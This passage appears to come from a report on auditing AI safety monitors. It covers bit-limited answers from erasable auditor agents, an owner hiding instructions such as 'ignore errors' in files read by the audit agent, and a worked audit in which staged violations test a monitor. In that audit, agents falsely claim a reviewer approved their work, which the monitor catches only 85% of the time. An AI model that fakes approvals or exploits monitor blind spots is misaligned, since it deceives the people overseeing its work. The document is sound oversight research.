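Limiting the possible answers to each question limits how much information can leak. Choosing among four answers conveys at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key or a model. But a single bit can reveal whether a developer has abandoned a particular training method, so people should still approve the list of questions.

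One of the design's three weaknesses for an audit is that the owner could hide an instruction to the agent in its files, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text from the agent without making the audit worse, and relies on the signed record to expose the trick later.

The small models that fit inside the protected hardware may not be good enough. The prototype can send material to an outside frontier model instead, but then the owner must trust that model's supplier not to keep the material. The owner also provides the access key for the outside model it prefers, so in an audit the auditee could choose the auditor's model.

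Finally, the signatory cannot recheck a one-word answer, and the system encrypts its detailed log so that only the owner can read it. An audit could require the owner to keep the log and the original files, and to show a random sample of them to an inspector both sides accept. This would give up some secrecy, but otherwise the signatory would have to trust the agent's answers without checking them.

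A fixed program avoids some of these difficulties. An article in Lawfare points out that all parties can inspect code down to the byte, which they can't do with a human inspector. It describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined worked with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic to run jointly inspected code on private data. Both sides can also confirm that an AI auditor is running the agreed model, but they can't predict from its files how it will respond to every transcript. Erasable agents are therefore best for questions too open-ended for a fixed program.

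### The running example from engagement to certificate

Suppose a third party appoints and pays a firm to audit the monitor. Before any testing, people at the firm choose five kinds of violation and write down what counts as each. They also set the standard at a minimum of 90% detection for every kind. The developer starts signing its logs at least a month before the audit, and an outside witness keeps the hashes.

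A program checks the month's 100,000 transcripts against the witness's hashes and confirms that every use of a sensitive password has a matching transcript. Agents from several model families then stage 305 violations, 61 of each kind, in an isolated copy of the developer's system. A person spends about 25 hours reading all of them to confirm that each is a violation. A program mixes them into the monitor's normal workload and counts how many the monitor flags.

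Meanwhile, agents search the month's real transcripts and flag 5,075, most of them false alarms. People read a random 1,000 of these in about 83 hours and find 16 violations, 14 of which the monitor had flagged. Sixteen violations are too few to confirm that the monitor catches 90%, but they would probably have revealed a monitor that did well on staged violations and very badly on real ones.

The monitor caught 293 of the 305 staged violations (96%), easily enough to support the overall claim. But in nine of its 12 misses, an agent had falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved its work. The monitor caught only 52 of the 61 violations of that kind (85%), and it missed no more than one of any other kind.

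The developer replies that false approvals do little harm because a person checks every code change before release. That argument relies on another control, so someone from the firm asks for the release records and interviews the engineers who do the checking. Suppose the records show that some changes were released without a check. The agents could have found the missing checks in the records, but it took a person to see that the developer's argument depended on every change being checked.

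The signatory reads the 12 misses and rechecks 59 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts without seeing the earlier verdicts, which takes about six hours in total. Altogether, people have spent about 115 hours reading transcripts. Random sampling would have taken them 2,400 hours to find just 29 violations.

She refuses to certify that the monitor meets the standard for all five kinds. If the scheme allows a narrower certificate, she can sign one for the other four, stating the monitor's version and the test conditions and listing false approvals as a failure. The certificate lapses when the developer replaces the model behind the monitor. A program detects the replacement, agents stage a new set of violations, and a person decides whether to issue a new certificate.
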